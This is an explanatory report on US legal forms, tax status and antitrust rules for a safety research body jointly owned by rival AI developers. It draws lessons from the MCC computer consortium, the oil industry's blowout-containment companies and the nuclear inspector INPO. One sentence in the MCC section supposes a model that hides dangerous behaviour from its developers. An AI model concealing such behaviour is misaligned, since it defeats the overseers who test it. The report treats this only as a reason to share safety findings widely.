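# Legal forms for a jointly owned AI safety research body

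## The three legal forms and the law they rest on

A shared body for AI safety research is an incorporated organisation that competing AI developers set up together, either to do safety work or to pay others for it. Companies in other industries have built such bodies for decades to pool research budgets or inspect one another's plants. In the United States, the founders have broadly three options. They can own a company together, belong to a nonprofit that has members but no shareholders, or work through a body that a government creates or empowers by law. Tax law and antitrust law also apply, and the founders have to deal with each separately.

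### Why firms would incorporate

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists what competing developers could usefully do together. They could test one another's models for dangerous behaviour, report incidents and near misses, exchange evaluation methods, share computing power for safety work, build models solely for evaluation, and agree on technical standards. Grants to outside researchers would fit with these activities. Felstead's list also includes an agreed pause in development once a model breaches a safety threshold, which raises legal problems that the other activities mostly don't.

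Some of this work needs no organisation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, each ran its own internal safety evaluations on the other's models. An exchange like that takes an agreement and some staff time. But as Felstead pointed out, both firms had already released those models. Testing unreleased models requires someone to hold the secrets of several rivals at once, year after year, and none of the rivals is well placed to do so.

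A corporation is a legal person, so it can employ people, own things and sue in its own name. It can hire researchers who answer to no single member, and it can receive confidential test results from each firm under a duty not to pass them to the others. It can also own what its staff invent. This matters because, under the default rule of US patent law, each co-owner of a patent may use it without the consent of the others and without paying them, and all the co-owners normally have to join a lawsuit against an infringer. Rivals who own patents jointly under a contract alone would have to negotiate around both rules.

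The other reason to form a corporation is that it makes the firms' payments easier to collect. A contract can oblige five firms to pay, but if one stops, the other four must decide which of them will sue and for what loss. A corporation is a separate legal person, so it is owed the money itself and can collect it. However, it costs money to run and is harder to leave than a contract, so a contract is probably better for a single round of testing.

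### Company, nonprofit and state-chartered body

Corporations in the United States are governed mostly by state law, which varies. According to *The Model Business Corporation Act at 75* in Business Law Today, thirty-six jurisdictions have adopted all or part of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template from the American Bar Association. Delaware, where many large companies incorporate, has its own statute. Most of the rules below are defaults that founders can change in their charter or by agreement.

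In a *jointly owned company*, the founding firms own the shares of a corporation or the interests in a limited liability company (LLC). A corporation's shareholders vote in proportion to their shares unless they arrange otherwise, and they often do, for instance by giving each founder one board seat. An LLC is more flexible, because its operating agreement can settle nearly everything, including whether there is a board.

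A *nonprofit nonstock corporation* has members instead of shareholders. A member may have a vote, but it has no share to sell and receives no dividend. Some have no voting members, so the directors choose their own successors.

The *state-chartered body* is the most loosely defined of the three forms. A legislature may create a new body by statute, or an agency may designate an existing private corporation and give it a public task. In the second case, the body rests on both its corporate charter and its public mandate, and it can lose the mandate and still exist.

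| | Jointly owned company | Nonprofit nonstock corporation | State-chartered body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The founding firms | Nobody; members have rights but no equity | Usually nobody, sometimes the government |
| Who elects the board | Shareholders, or whoever the LLC agreement names | Voting members, or the sitting directors | Whoever the statute or the bylaws name, often public officials for some seats |
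| Where surplus money goes | To the owners, if the board declares a dividend; otherwise it stays in the company | Back into the body's own work | Wherever the law directs, usually back into the work |
| Who can dissolve it | Usually the board together with a majority of the shares; in an LLC, the vote its agreement sets | Usually the board together with the voting members | The legislature, if it created the body; otherwise the corporation's own board and members |

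Financially, the forms differ most in who receives the remaining assets when the body dissolves. After paying its creditors, a company distributes what is left to its shareholders. A charity must transfer its remaining assets to another charitable or public purpose. Many states let an industry association distribute what is left to its members if it holds no charitable assets.

### Tax status is a separate choice

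Incorporating as a nonprofit does not by itself exempt a body from federal income tax. The state registers the corporation, but the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, sets the conditions for exemption, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides whether a body meets them. A nonstock corporation may therefore be a tax-exempt charity, a tax-exempt industry association or an ordinary taxpayer. A state-chartered body may also hold one of these exempt statuses, but a jointly owned company that exists to pay its owners cannot.

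The first of the two relevant sections of the tax code, 501(c)(3), covers charities. The body's founding documents must limit it to exempt purposes and dedicate its assets to them, and all but an insubstantial part of its work must serve those purposes. It may lobby only a little and may not take part in election campaigns. The exempt purposes include education and science, but under Treasury regulations a scientific body does not qualify if it does research only for the companies that created it, or if it keeps most of its patents and processes from the public. Rival AI firms that found a charity must therefore accept that competitors outside the group can also use its research.

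Exemption is harder to get for testing. The tax code lists "testing for public safety" as an exempt purpose, and the regulations give the example of testing consumer electrical products for safety. But in 1968 the IRS refused exemption to a nonprofit that mainly tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, reasoning that the work served the manufacturers. A body that tested its members' models before release would have to explain why its case was different.

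A charity with few donors may also fail to qualify as a public charity. Under the usual test, it should draw about a third of its support from the public, and gifts from any one private donor count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of total support. If five firms supplied all the money, only 10 per cent would count as public support. The body would then risk being classed as a private foundation, which is barred from most sales, leases and loans with its large donors. A developer could give such a foundation computing time but probably could not charge for it.

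Section 501(c)(6) covers business leagues, which include trade associations and chambers of commerce. To qualify, the body must promote a common business interest and improve conditions in a whole line of business rather than perform particular services for individual members. The Supreme Court applied the line-of-business requirement in *National Muffler Dealers Association v. United States* (1979), where it denied exemption to an association of dealers franchised by one muffler brand. Developers of competing AI models have a stronger case than those dealers because they do not share a brand, but a league that served five firms at the expense of the rest of the industry would be open to the same objection. Incident reporting and common standards fit this status well, but testing each member's own product looks like a service to that member.

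Both sections prohibit *private inurement*, which means that no part of the body's net earnings may go to its insiders. The body may pay reasonable salaries and fair prices for real services, but it may not pay its founders out of the surplus at the end of the year. Donors can generally deduct gifts to a charity as charitable gifts, unless the charity is exempt only for public safety testing. A firm that pays dues to an association usually deducts them as a business expense instead, less any part that goes to lobbying.

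### What the antitrust statute does

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, chiefly those that fix prices, divide markets or limit output, and don't consider any justification for them. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A private plaintiff who wins can ordinarily collect three times its actual loss, known as treble damages. Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the prospect of years of such litigation deters safety collaboration even where the firms would probably win.

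Forming a separate corporation does not exempt its founders from section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court held that football teams that licensed their trademarks through a common company were still separate actors making an agreement. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) does help. Congress passed the first version in 1984 for joint research, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

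The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a joint venture as "any group of activities" by two or more persons for certain purposes, including experimentation, the systematic study of phenomena, the testing of engineering techniques, and the exchange and analysis of research information. Felstead concluded that joint work on red-teaming protocols (procedures for attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and the exchange of technical benchmarks would likely qualify. The list also includes the "testing of models", although the drafters in 1984 almost certainly had physical prototypes in mind. The participants don't need to form a corporation, but the rule-of-reason protection for joint ventures extends only to persons "making or performing a contract". Felstead noted that informal cooperation may therefore fall outside it. A written founding agreement removes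 that doubt.

Congress then took several kinds of conduct out of the definition:

- exchanging information about costs, prices, sales, marketing or members' own production, unless the venture reasonably requires it;
- restricting how members market, distribute or produce their own products;
- dividing markets;
- restricting members' other research, or the sale and licensing of what they invented elsewhere, unless this is reasonably necessary to stop misappropriation of the venture's results or of proprietary information that members contributed.

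A testing body will rely heavily on the words "reasonably required", because it can hardly schedule its work without knowing roughly when each member plans to launch. The restrictions on members' own products are a bigger obstacle. Felstead thought that the NCRPA may not cover an agreement to pause development or hold back a release, because such an agreement limits output, and he proposed a narrow amendment. If the statute does not cover an agreement, ordinary antitrust law decides whether it is legal, and may treat an agreed limit on output as illegal *per se*.

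The Department of Justice's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a chapter of guidance for its antitrust staff, explains that the rule of reason and the special rules on legal fees apply automatically to activity inside the definition. Under those fee rules, a plaintiff who substantially prevails recovers its costs, while a successful defendant recovers its own only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. The limit on damages applies only if the venture files for it.

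The parties have 90 days from signing the written agreement that forms the venture to tell the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who the parties are and what the venture is for. The Justice Department should publish a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 30 days. The rest of the filing stays confidential. Protection begins on publication, or after the 30 days if the notice is late. That fallback has been useful. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1999) appeared eleven months after the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an early registrant and a research company jointly owned by rival firms, reported a change of membership in March 1998. The parties have 90 days to report each such change.

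After that, a plaintiff who sues over conduct within the scope of the notification can recover only actual damages, plus interest, costs and a reasonable legal fee. If the plaintiff proved a loss of $100 million, the founders would owe $100 million plus those additional amounts, instead of $300 million. The limit also applies to claims under similar state laws. A venture that produces a product or service must meet further conditions, including having its principal production facilities in the United States, but a body that only does research need not meet them.

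Filing a notification does not mean the government has approved the venture. The Department of Justice reviews each notification partly to decide whether to open an inquiry, but it prepares the public notice either way. Neither side in a later lawsuit may use the agencies' response to the filing as evidence on the merits.

The 2004 amendment, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, gave the same protections to organisations that write voluntary consensus standards, while they are doing that work. To qualify, a body's procedures must provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A closed group of five developers voting among themselves would struggle to meet these requirements. Congress also excluded "the parties participating in the standards development organization" from the definition. A company that sends an engineer to the drafting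 committee and stands to benefit from the result can therefore still be liable for treble damages. The law firm Venable (2004) reported significant criticism of the new law on this point. AI developers in a registered venture have the benefit of the damages cap when the venture researches how to measure a dangerous capability, but they may lose it when the venture turns the measurement into a standard.

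Under the NCRPA, a joint venture can still violate antitrust law, lose in court and pay damages, so the act is not an antitrust exemption. Felstead compared it with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which does contain an exemption, providing that exchanging certain threat information "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight of proposals to slow AI development jointly, therefore describes the NCRPA as "only partial protection".

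The rule of reason does not guarantee protection for safety work either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. As Felstead recounted, the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Joint research is much easier to defend than that ban, since it adds knowledge and leaves each firm free to compete. Because the law distinguishes between the two, developers, regulators and lawyers argued through the autumn of 2026 about whether safety coordination needs an exemption. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one.

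Under these rules, two bodies with the same legal form and tax status can still work very differently, so who pays, who owns, and who decides must be established in each case. Funding, ownership and control do not always go together. A nonprofit with no owner may depend on one large contributor, equal shareholders may give one shareholder a veto, and directors appointed by member firms owe their legal duties to the body itself.

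## MCC, a research company owned by its competitors

In 1982 William C. Norris, founder of the computer maker Control Data, persuaded other American computer and chip firms to fund a joint research laboratory. By most accounts ten firms joined at the start, including Motorola, Digital Equipment and Advanced Micro Devices, and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) began work in January 1983. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*, the firms were very reluctant to share information. Norris won them over by pointing to Japan, which planned a "fifth-generation" computer that would approximate human thought. He wanted them to pool their money for what he called pre-competitive research. MCC would develop basic technologies, and each member would turn them into its own products and compete as before.

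MCC was the first for-profit research consortium in the United States, according to the IC2 Institute's summary of *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, a 1994 book by David Gibson and Everett Rogers. The founders probably chose a company because they meant to keep the results for themselves, and the tax rules for charities and business leagues would have made that difficult. A company could also license its patents and pay the proceeds to its shareholders. MCC was older than the NCRPA, so at first it had no special protection in antitrust suits. It filed its first notification with the Department of Justice in December 1984.

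### What a share bought

Each founder made a one-time payment of $500,000 for its shares. MCC later raised the price to $1 million and then cut it to $250,000. *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability* (Cassiman, 1998) describes how the shares gave each firm one seat on the board, which MCC's chief executive chaired. A firm that paid for most of the research therefore had the same number of seats as a firm that paid for very little.

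The research money came separately. The founders considered 19 possible programmes and kept the four that attracted the most support. Each shareholder had to fund at least one of the four, and it received the results only of those it funded. The Office of Technology Assessment (1985), in *New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D*, listed the four and their planned lengths:

- semiconductor packaging, meaning the housing and wiring that protect a chip and connect it to other parts (six years);
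- tools for writing software (seven to eight years);
- computer-aided design and manufacturing (eight years);
- advanced computer architecture, including artificial intelligence (ten years).

MCC then had 20 shareholders and expected to spend $50 million to $60 million a year, an average of $2.5 million to $3 million per shareholder. The ten founders' entry fees totalled $5 million, which would have covered about a month of that spending. MCC therefore depended on programme fees almost from the beginning. A firm could keep its share and board seat while cutting back the research it paid for, and several did so within a few years.

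Chip and computer makers bought shares first, followed by aerospace companies such as Boeing and Lockheed, and later by telephone companies. IBM, the largest computer company, stayed out. Firms that did not want a share could become associates for much less money, according to Texas Monthly.

| | Shareholder | Associate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of joining | $500,000 once; later $1 million, then $250,000 | $25,000 a year; from 1993, $5,000 for small businesses and $2,500 for universities |
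| Board seat | One | None |
| Research projects | Had to fund at least one programme | Shut out until 1988, then allowed to take part |
| Results | Those of the programmes it funded | Limited information about MCC's work |

In 1988 MCC needed money and wanted to recruit associates, so it let firms without shares take part in research projects alongside the shareholders. This made a share much less valuable, because a company interested in a single project now had little reason to buy one unless it wanted a vote on how MCC was run.

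To bring MCC to Austin, the University of Texas offered land and a building that would cost about $20 million, at a rent of $1 a year, and local banks subsidised mortgages for the staff. Apart from this help, private firms paid for all of MCC's early work.

### From a sponsor's payment to a licence

One piece of database software went through every stage from payment to licence. The sponsors bought their shares and then paid for a programme in which MCC researcher Katherine Hammer wrote software that automatically moved large amounts of data between databases. The sponsors were entitled to the software, but it was a research prototype that needed more investment before anyone could sell it, and none of them wanted to make that investment.

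MCC's chief executive at the time, Grant Dove, disliked losing staff, but he sometimes let researchers leave and take their work to market. In 1990 Hammer became president of a new company, Evolutionary Technologies Incorporated (ETI). MCC's licensing arrangements with such spin-offs guaranteed it payments if they made a profit. ETI made $3.5 million in its first full year of sales and twice that in the next, so the software evidently had buyers whom the firms sponsoring the research had missed.

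Dove's successor, Craig Fields, made this a policy. Members had the first chance to invest in developing a technology, and if they declined, MCC could offer it to outsiders. According to Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots*, MCC had concluded by then that its technology was good but earned its members too little. In September 1992, with the board's unanimous approval, Fields set up a subsidiary, MCC Ventures, to license and commercialise research from MCC and outside firms.

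MCC's first outside partner was RTB Technology, a small firm that stacked chips to fit more of them into a package. A competitor, Staktek, sued, claiming that RTB was using Staktek's proprietary information. The plaintiffs did not accuse any MCC employee of direct involvement, but MCC had signed a joint enterprise agreement with RTB, and in 1994 a jury awarded $26.75 million in damages against MCC. Its general counsel protested that the award would bankrupt the company, and MCC settled for an undisclosed sum. The members were probably safe from liability, since shareholders ordinarily risk only what they have invested, but the laboratory they relied on nearly closed over a product that its staff had not invented.

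### Staff, secrecy and unread reports

MCC's founders expected member companies to lend it researchers for several years, who would then take the technology back to their employers. Under the original plan, only about a quarter of the professional staff would come from outside the member companies.

MCC's first chief executive, the retired admiral and former CIA deputy director Bobby Ray Inman, turned down most of the members' candidates. He told The Christian Science Monitor in 1985 (*US firms see competitive edge in 'co-op' approach to costly R&D*) that there was a "mismatch" between the people MCC needed and the people the members offered. He later told Texas Monthly that the firms sent the researchers they could spare. Firms had good reason to keep their best engineers, because lending one meant losing that person's work for years while competitors shared the benefit.

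So Inman hired from outside the shareholder companies. In about 1984, shareholders had supplied 40 per cent of MCC's 173 professionals. By September 1985, they had supplied roughly 35 per cent of 261. Figures for 1986 that Cassiman took from Gibson and Rogers imply a share of about 15 per cent. The new staff had strong credentials. Nearly half of MCC's scientists had doctorates, and 90 per cent of the researchers who visited Austin and received an offer accepted it.

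However, few of them knew anyone at the firms that were supposed to use their work. MCC sent out written reports, but Inman found that people weren't reading them. Gibson told Texas Monthly about an employee of one member who saw something useful in a report but could not get the money for a two-day trip from Dallas to Austin. Laszlo Belady, who ran the software programme, said that when a member did send someone to review MCC's work, it often sent one of its own researchers, who saw MCC as a rival for the same budget. NCR, a maker of business computers, was an exception. It regularly sent visiting scientists to look for technology it could use, which suggests that a member could overcome the barrier if it was prepared to make the effort.

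Members also shared little information with MCC. Jerry Werner, a former MCC researcher, recalled that members would not describe their technical problems in detail because they feared that competitors would hear of them. MCC's researchers then had to guess what the members wanted. Between 1985 and 1988, the computer-aided design programme used the programming language LISP in 70 per cent of its software. None of the members ever adopted LISP, and a new industry of commercial design tools overtook the software before MCC could rewrite it.

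The funding rule also divided MCC internally, since a firm that paid only for packaging had no right to the results in software. A reporter for the Los Angeles Times (1986) found locked doors and rows of numbered offices with no indication of who worked in them or on what. Restricting results to the firms that paid for them may be reasonable for chip packaging, where a firm that does not pay has a worse product, but it would suit AI safety research badly. If one group of developers paid to find out how a model hides dangerous behaviour, the other members could go on releasing models with the same fault.

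### Whether weak control was an advantage

Members complained that they had too little control over MCC, but Cassiman argued that MCC worked partly because of this. In his model, each member can pay to find out which projects would be most profitable and then press the board to choose them, but all the members share the gain. Suppose a review costs $150,000 and improves the research by $2 million. A sole owner would pay for it. With 20 equal members, each gains only $100,000, so none of them will pay for the review alone. Cassiman showed that members do less reviewing in total as their number rises. Researchers then have more freedom to choose their own projects, so able people who might otherwise have stayed at a university are more willing to join.

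MCC's staff turnover fits this account. Under Inman, 3 per cent of researchers left each year, compared with an average of 10 per cent at American corporations. After he left, the member firms moved responsibility for MCC from their top executives to their division managers. These managers knew more about the work, so they could check it more easily, and they wanted results within one to three years. Turnover rose to 20 per cent under Dove. It reached 30 per cent in 1990, when Fields began to evaluate each programme as a separate profit centre, and then settled at around 17 per cent once MCC encouraged spin-offs. By 1991 all nine original programme directors whom Cassiman traced had left.

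But this evidence comes from one company over about a decade, and several things changed at once. Dove had very little money for new projects, and researchers may have left for that reason rather than because managers interfered. Each programme also had fewer sponsors than MCC had members, so sponsors had less incentive to leave the checking to others than the full membership suggests. The argument still matters for AI developers, because a safety laboratory with many owners would be harder for any one of them to steer but might also do poor work for years before an owner looked closely enough to notice.

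### From shareholders to customers

Owners began to leave early. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *MCC High-Tech Consortium Selects New Chief* reported that Allied-Signal, Unisys and Lockheed would leave at the end of the year and that General Electric might follow. MCC would then have been open for five years, and its shortest original programme was meant to last six. At the meeting that chose Dove as chief, the board also agreed to consider government funding. By the mid-1990s, almost 40 per cent of MCC's budget came from government sources, and its annual revenue had fallen from a peak of $70 million to about $40 million.

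MCC's later NCRPA filings show in some detail what replaced the original owners. Boeing was a shareholder in the mid-1980s. A notice in the Federal Register (1995) shows that it no longer was by July 1994. In March 1998 MCC listed Boeing again, this time as an associate, on cheaper terms and without a seat on the board.

Shares also changed hands, mostly because of mergers and demergers elsewhere. AT&T, which had bought NCR and then spun it off, passed its share to NCR, a change the Department of Justice published in April 1998. According to the March 1998 filing, Raytheon took over a share after buying the Hughes Aircraft business, and the research contractor SAIC was obtaining the share of Bellcore, the telephone companies' joint laboratory, after merging with it. Ceridian, as Norris's Control Data was now called, transferred its share to General Dynamics, which had just bought its defence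 electronics business. The company that had started MCC therefore no longer owned any of it. According to the same filing, Texas Instruments became a shareholder, apparently without a merger.

Associates joined and left more quickly. A Department of Justice notice published in March 1997 listed NationsBank and the research firm BBN as new associates, and both had declined to rejoin a year later. TradeWave, an Austin company, was listed as a new associate in the Federal Register (1996) and withdrew the next year. The CIA and Intel joined in 1997. In early 1999 the oil company Mobil became an associate, and the Department of Justice listed Rafael, an Israeli firm, as a foreign associate.

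Other firms signed up for one project at a time. Amoco Technology paid into a single study of optoelectronics, according to a 1994 notice from the Department of Justice. A Canadian subsidiary of IBM joined a project on packaging for portable devices. Between 1996 and 1998, a project called Low Cost Portables attracted firms including Nokia, Nortel, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola, Intel and 3M. Nokia was Finnish and Nortel Canadian, although MCC's founders had set it up to defend American firms against foreign ones. By then MCC operated much like a contract research firm, selling projects to whoever wanted them.

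MCC was still filing membership changes with the Department of Justice in March 2000. In June its board voted to dissolve the company. Only a few employees were left by that autumn, and it reportedly filed formal dissolution papers in 2004.

### Why MCC shrank and closed

The company form caused some of the trouble. It made spin-offs and equity a natural way to reward staff, and MCC's spokesman, Bill Stotesbery, said that researchers came to assume their work would end up in a spin-off. Board members worried that MCC was losing good people to its own ventures. John McRary, who replaced Fields in 1994, dissolved MCC Ventures soon after he arrived. But the first owners to leave had announced their departures in 1987, three years before the first spin-off, so spin-offs cannot explain why the membership began to break up. The rule that let members choose and drop programmes contributed more to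 the breakup, and a nonprofit could have written the same rule into its bylaws.

Results also differed within MCC, under the same shareholders, board and charter. The packaging programme improved chip modules and wiring boards and helped develop a way of attaching chips to flexible tape, while much of the software work produced nothing useful. Barry Whalen, who led the packaging work, had spent twenty years at the technology company TRW, whereas many of Inman's other recruits had little industry experience. The choice of staff and subject seems to have mattered more than the legal form.

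This supports the explanation most insiders gave, that MCC was bad at passing its technology to members. In 1992 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote that hiring so many staff from outside "appears to have" hindered the transfer. Leonard Weisberg, a Honeywell executive, complained that his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing for it, though by 1998 Honeywell was paying for an MCC project again. The members were partly to blame, since they withheld their best people and often ignored the reports.

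The members' own circumstances explain the timing of the early departures better than anything that happened at MCC. Many of the founding firms had invested heavily in mainframe computers, a business that collapsed in the late 1980s. Gibson thought it was probably easier for a firm to cut its payments to MCC than to lay off its own staff. The Los Angeles Times attributed the exits of Allied-Signal and Unisys to mergers, and Lockheed said it was leaving for financial reasons, not because it was dissatisfied with the research. Lockheed's statement deserves some doubt, since a departing member has little to gain from criticising its former partners, but the mergers did happen. The Japanese threat that had brought the firms together was also fading.

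Weak technology transfer, more than hard times, probably explains why so few firms voted in 2000 to keep the whole laboratory going. The vote came at the end of a long technology boom, when many of the remaining members could easily have afforded MCC. By then most of them were buying individual projects that they could have commissioned elsewhere. In the 1980s, however, the funding rule had meant that MCC's research was cut whenever a member had a bad year. Rival AI developers who set up a company like MCC would face the same risk unless they committed their research payments, as well as the price of their shares, for as long as the research was meant to last.

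## Two safety bodies founded after accidents in oil and nuclear power

MCC's owners could cut their research payments in a bad year and keep selling computers. The oil companies and nuclear utilities that founded safety bodies after major accidents had less freedom to stop paying. Oil companies needed drilling permits, while utilities needed insurance and had to satisfy a regulator that could close their plants. The oil companies set up a jointly owned company and the utilities set up a nonprofit, so comparing them helps show how much depends on legal form and how much on outside pressure.

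### A jointly owned company for containing blowouts

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo oil well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. BP, which operated the well, took almost three months to cap it. Six days after it did, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would build equipment to contain similar blowouts in future. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential Oil Spill Commission's 2011 report, the four firms committed $1 billion to start-up costs. Claims Journal's *Big Oil Companies Plan $1 Billion Gulf Containment Project* (2010) reported that they would also cover any additional costs.

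Most accounts call the resulting body, the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), a nonprofit, but it has owners. A Department of Justice notice published in May 2011 identifies it as a Delaware limited liability company, and *Marine Well Containment Company* (Massey, 2011), a presentation by its chief executive, lists "10 members, each with an equal share and an equal vote". Delaware allows an LLC to pursue purposes other than profit, so both descriptions can be correct.

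The founders filed their NCRPA notification on 18 August 2010, almost four months before they formed the company, which the act allows.

In September 2010 ExxonMobil announced that BP also planned to join and would provide its own underwater containment equipment. Apache, Anadarko, BHP Billiton, Statoil and Hess had also joined by 31 March 2011, when the formation period ended. When Apache joined, the Marine Well Containment Company (2011) explained that each member would own an equal part and share the costs of developing and running the system. Any firm that joined after March would also pay a surcharge, which gave undecided firms a reason to join sooner.

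The announcement gave no figure for what each member owed. If the owners split $1 billion equally, the four founders alone would each pay $250 million, but with ten owners each would pay $100 million. The founders therefore had good reason to admit competitors on equal terms, even though this cut each founder's vote from a quarter to a tenth.

BP and the five later members joined through subsidiaries. The names of several, such as Hess Offshore Response Company LLC in the Department of Justice's July 2011 notice, suggest that the parent companies set them up for this purpose. The arrangement probably protects the parent if a containment operation goes wrong and someone sues MWCC's owners.

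A firm that does not want to join MWCC can sign a service agreement and pay a fee for each well. Like a member, it can then cite MWCC's equipment when it applies for a drilling permit. Members have more control, since they vote on what MWCC buys and whom it employs. ExxonMobil also had influence through staff at the start. In *Testimony on “Gulf of Mexico”*, Massey (2011) told Congress that he was on loan from ExxonMobil, where he had worked for three decades.

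### The permit that made firms pay

The government suspended deepwater drilling after the spill. The founders' slides for an energy conference in October 2010, LSU Center for Energy Studies' *The Marine Well Containment System* (2010), described their plan as matching what the administration and Congress expected before drilling could safely resume. The government lifted the suspension that month. In November the Interior Department (2010) told operators that it would check whether each had access to equipment that could contain a deepwater blowout.

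The requirement is now a federal regulation. An operator must show that it has "access to and the ability to deploy" such equipment before the regulator will approve its drilling permit, according to the text published by FindLaw. A firm that has paid for a deepwater lease earns nothing from it without a permit, so the cost of access is easy to justify. gCaptain reports that regulators had approved more than 55 permits citing MWCC's system by the time MWCC demonstrated its capping stack, a 100-ton device that closes off a well at the seabed.

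However, the founders made their commitment in July, before the November notice. They acted on what they expected regulators to demand, and probably also because they feared that another spill would end deepwater drilling.

The regulation requires firms to have access to equipment, which they can get without owning anything together. The Oil Spill Commission reported that many smaller producers were worried about MWCC's cost and terms of access. In December 2010 a group of them formed a cooperative with Helix, a contractor whose vessels had worked on Macondo. Helix told Congress the following April that 23 companies had joined. They organised the cooperative under an existing oil spill response nonprofit, and it is now a separate company, HWCG LLC.

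HWCG gets much of its equipment by contract. JPT's *Well integrity/control* describes an agreement that took effect in 2021, under which HWCG pays Helix an annual fee to keep a response system available. HWCG's members receive a credit against the fee for each day they use certain Helix vessels. The members have also agreed to share equipment and other resources in an emergency. HWCG's *organization overview* lists the first permit to resume deepwater drilling after Macondo among the group's achievements. HWCG therefore satisfied the regulator at least as quickly as MWCC did, with much less capital.

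The Oil Spill Commission doubted that either group would keep up with the industry. Neither could deal with a rig that had collapsed onto its well, as one did in the Gulf in 1979, and neither planned to work below 10,000 feet, although companies could already drill deeper. The commission was more worried that neither had clearly set aside money for research. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, oil companies had founded another nonprofit, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, and promised money for research into better methods, but they soon lost interest. The commission proposed an independent advisory board for any such body, with members from industry, government and environmental groups.

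An advisory board could not have forced ten owners to spend money, but MWCC seems to have kept investing. AOG Digital's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project* reported an upgrade to MWCC's equipment when it still had nine members.

### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission on the accident told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

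INPO is a nonprofit, and most of its directors are chief executives of the utilities it inspects. Each utility pays dues according to the number of reactors it owns. The Oil Spill Commission, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, put INPO's 2010 budget at $99 million. If dues covered all of that, they averaged about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. INPO then had about 400 employees, including about 60 on long-term loan from utilities. It matched the industry's salaries, which government inspectorates often cannot do because their budgets are tighter.

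INPO inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site and two weeks at the site itself, where it also watched the staff respond to simulated events. It then took a week to write its report, and perhaps another to review it with INPO's president. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only at satisfying them.

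Borrowed inspectors take what they learn back to their own plants. MCC had hoped borrowed researchers would do the same, but its members did not lend their best people. Utilities probably risked less by lending staff, since many served separate territories and did not compete for customers.

INPO collects performance data between inspections. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, explained that a utility can use the data to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. INPO also shares useful lessons from its inspections without naming the plant.

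### What a poor grade costs a utility

INPO grades every site from 1, the best, to 5, which leads to a shutdown. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of the grades were 1, 40 to 50 per cent were 2, and 10 to 15 per cent were 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

When a plant receives a 4, INPO tells its managers and the utility's chief executive, and the plant must set out in writing how it will fix the problems. INPO also holds a conference for chief executives, usually in November, where INPO's president meets them in a private room, without their staff, and reveals every site's grade. According to the Oil Spill Commission, the chief executive responsible for the 4 has to explain it on the spot. The others may offer to lend people to help. At the conference dinner, INPO names only the plants that received a 1, so the wider audience does not hear about the 4.

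The grade also affects the cost of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, covers plant owners for damage to the plant, decontamination and interruptions to power production. NEIL charges sites with top grades less than sites with lower ones. Its staff visit INPO at least once a year to read the grades but may not take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and prove that it had equivalent oversight, and it might lose its cover. No utility had tried this by 2011.

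NEIL's members also have a financial interest in the safety of one another's plants. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries* reported that NEIL may demand up to ten times each member's annual premium in addition to the premium itself. It has never done so. But a utility that paid $5 million a year could owe another $50 million because of an accident at a plant it did not own, so its chief executive has a strong reason to care when another utility's plant is rated 4.

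INPO shares some information with the government. It meets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. This link mattered at Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, and eventually the NRC ordered a shutdown. When the utility submitted a plan to reopen, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

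People in the industry saw Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power. It is also evidence of how slowly private pressure can work, because the executives kept their jobs for more than three years after the first reports and lost them only after the regulator closed the plant.

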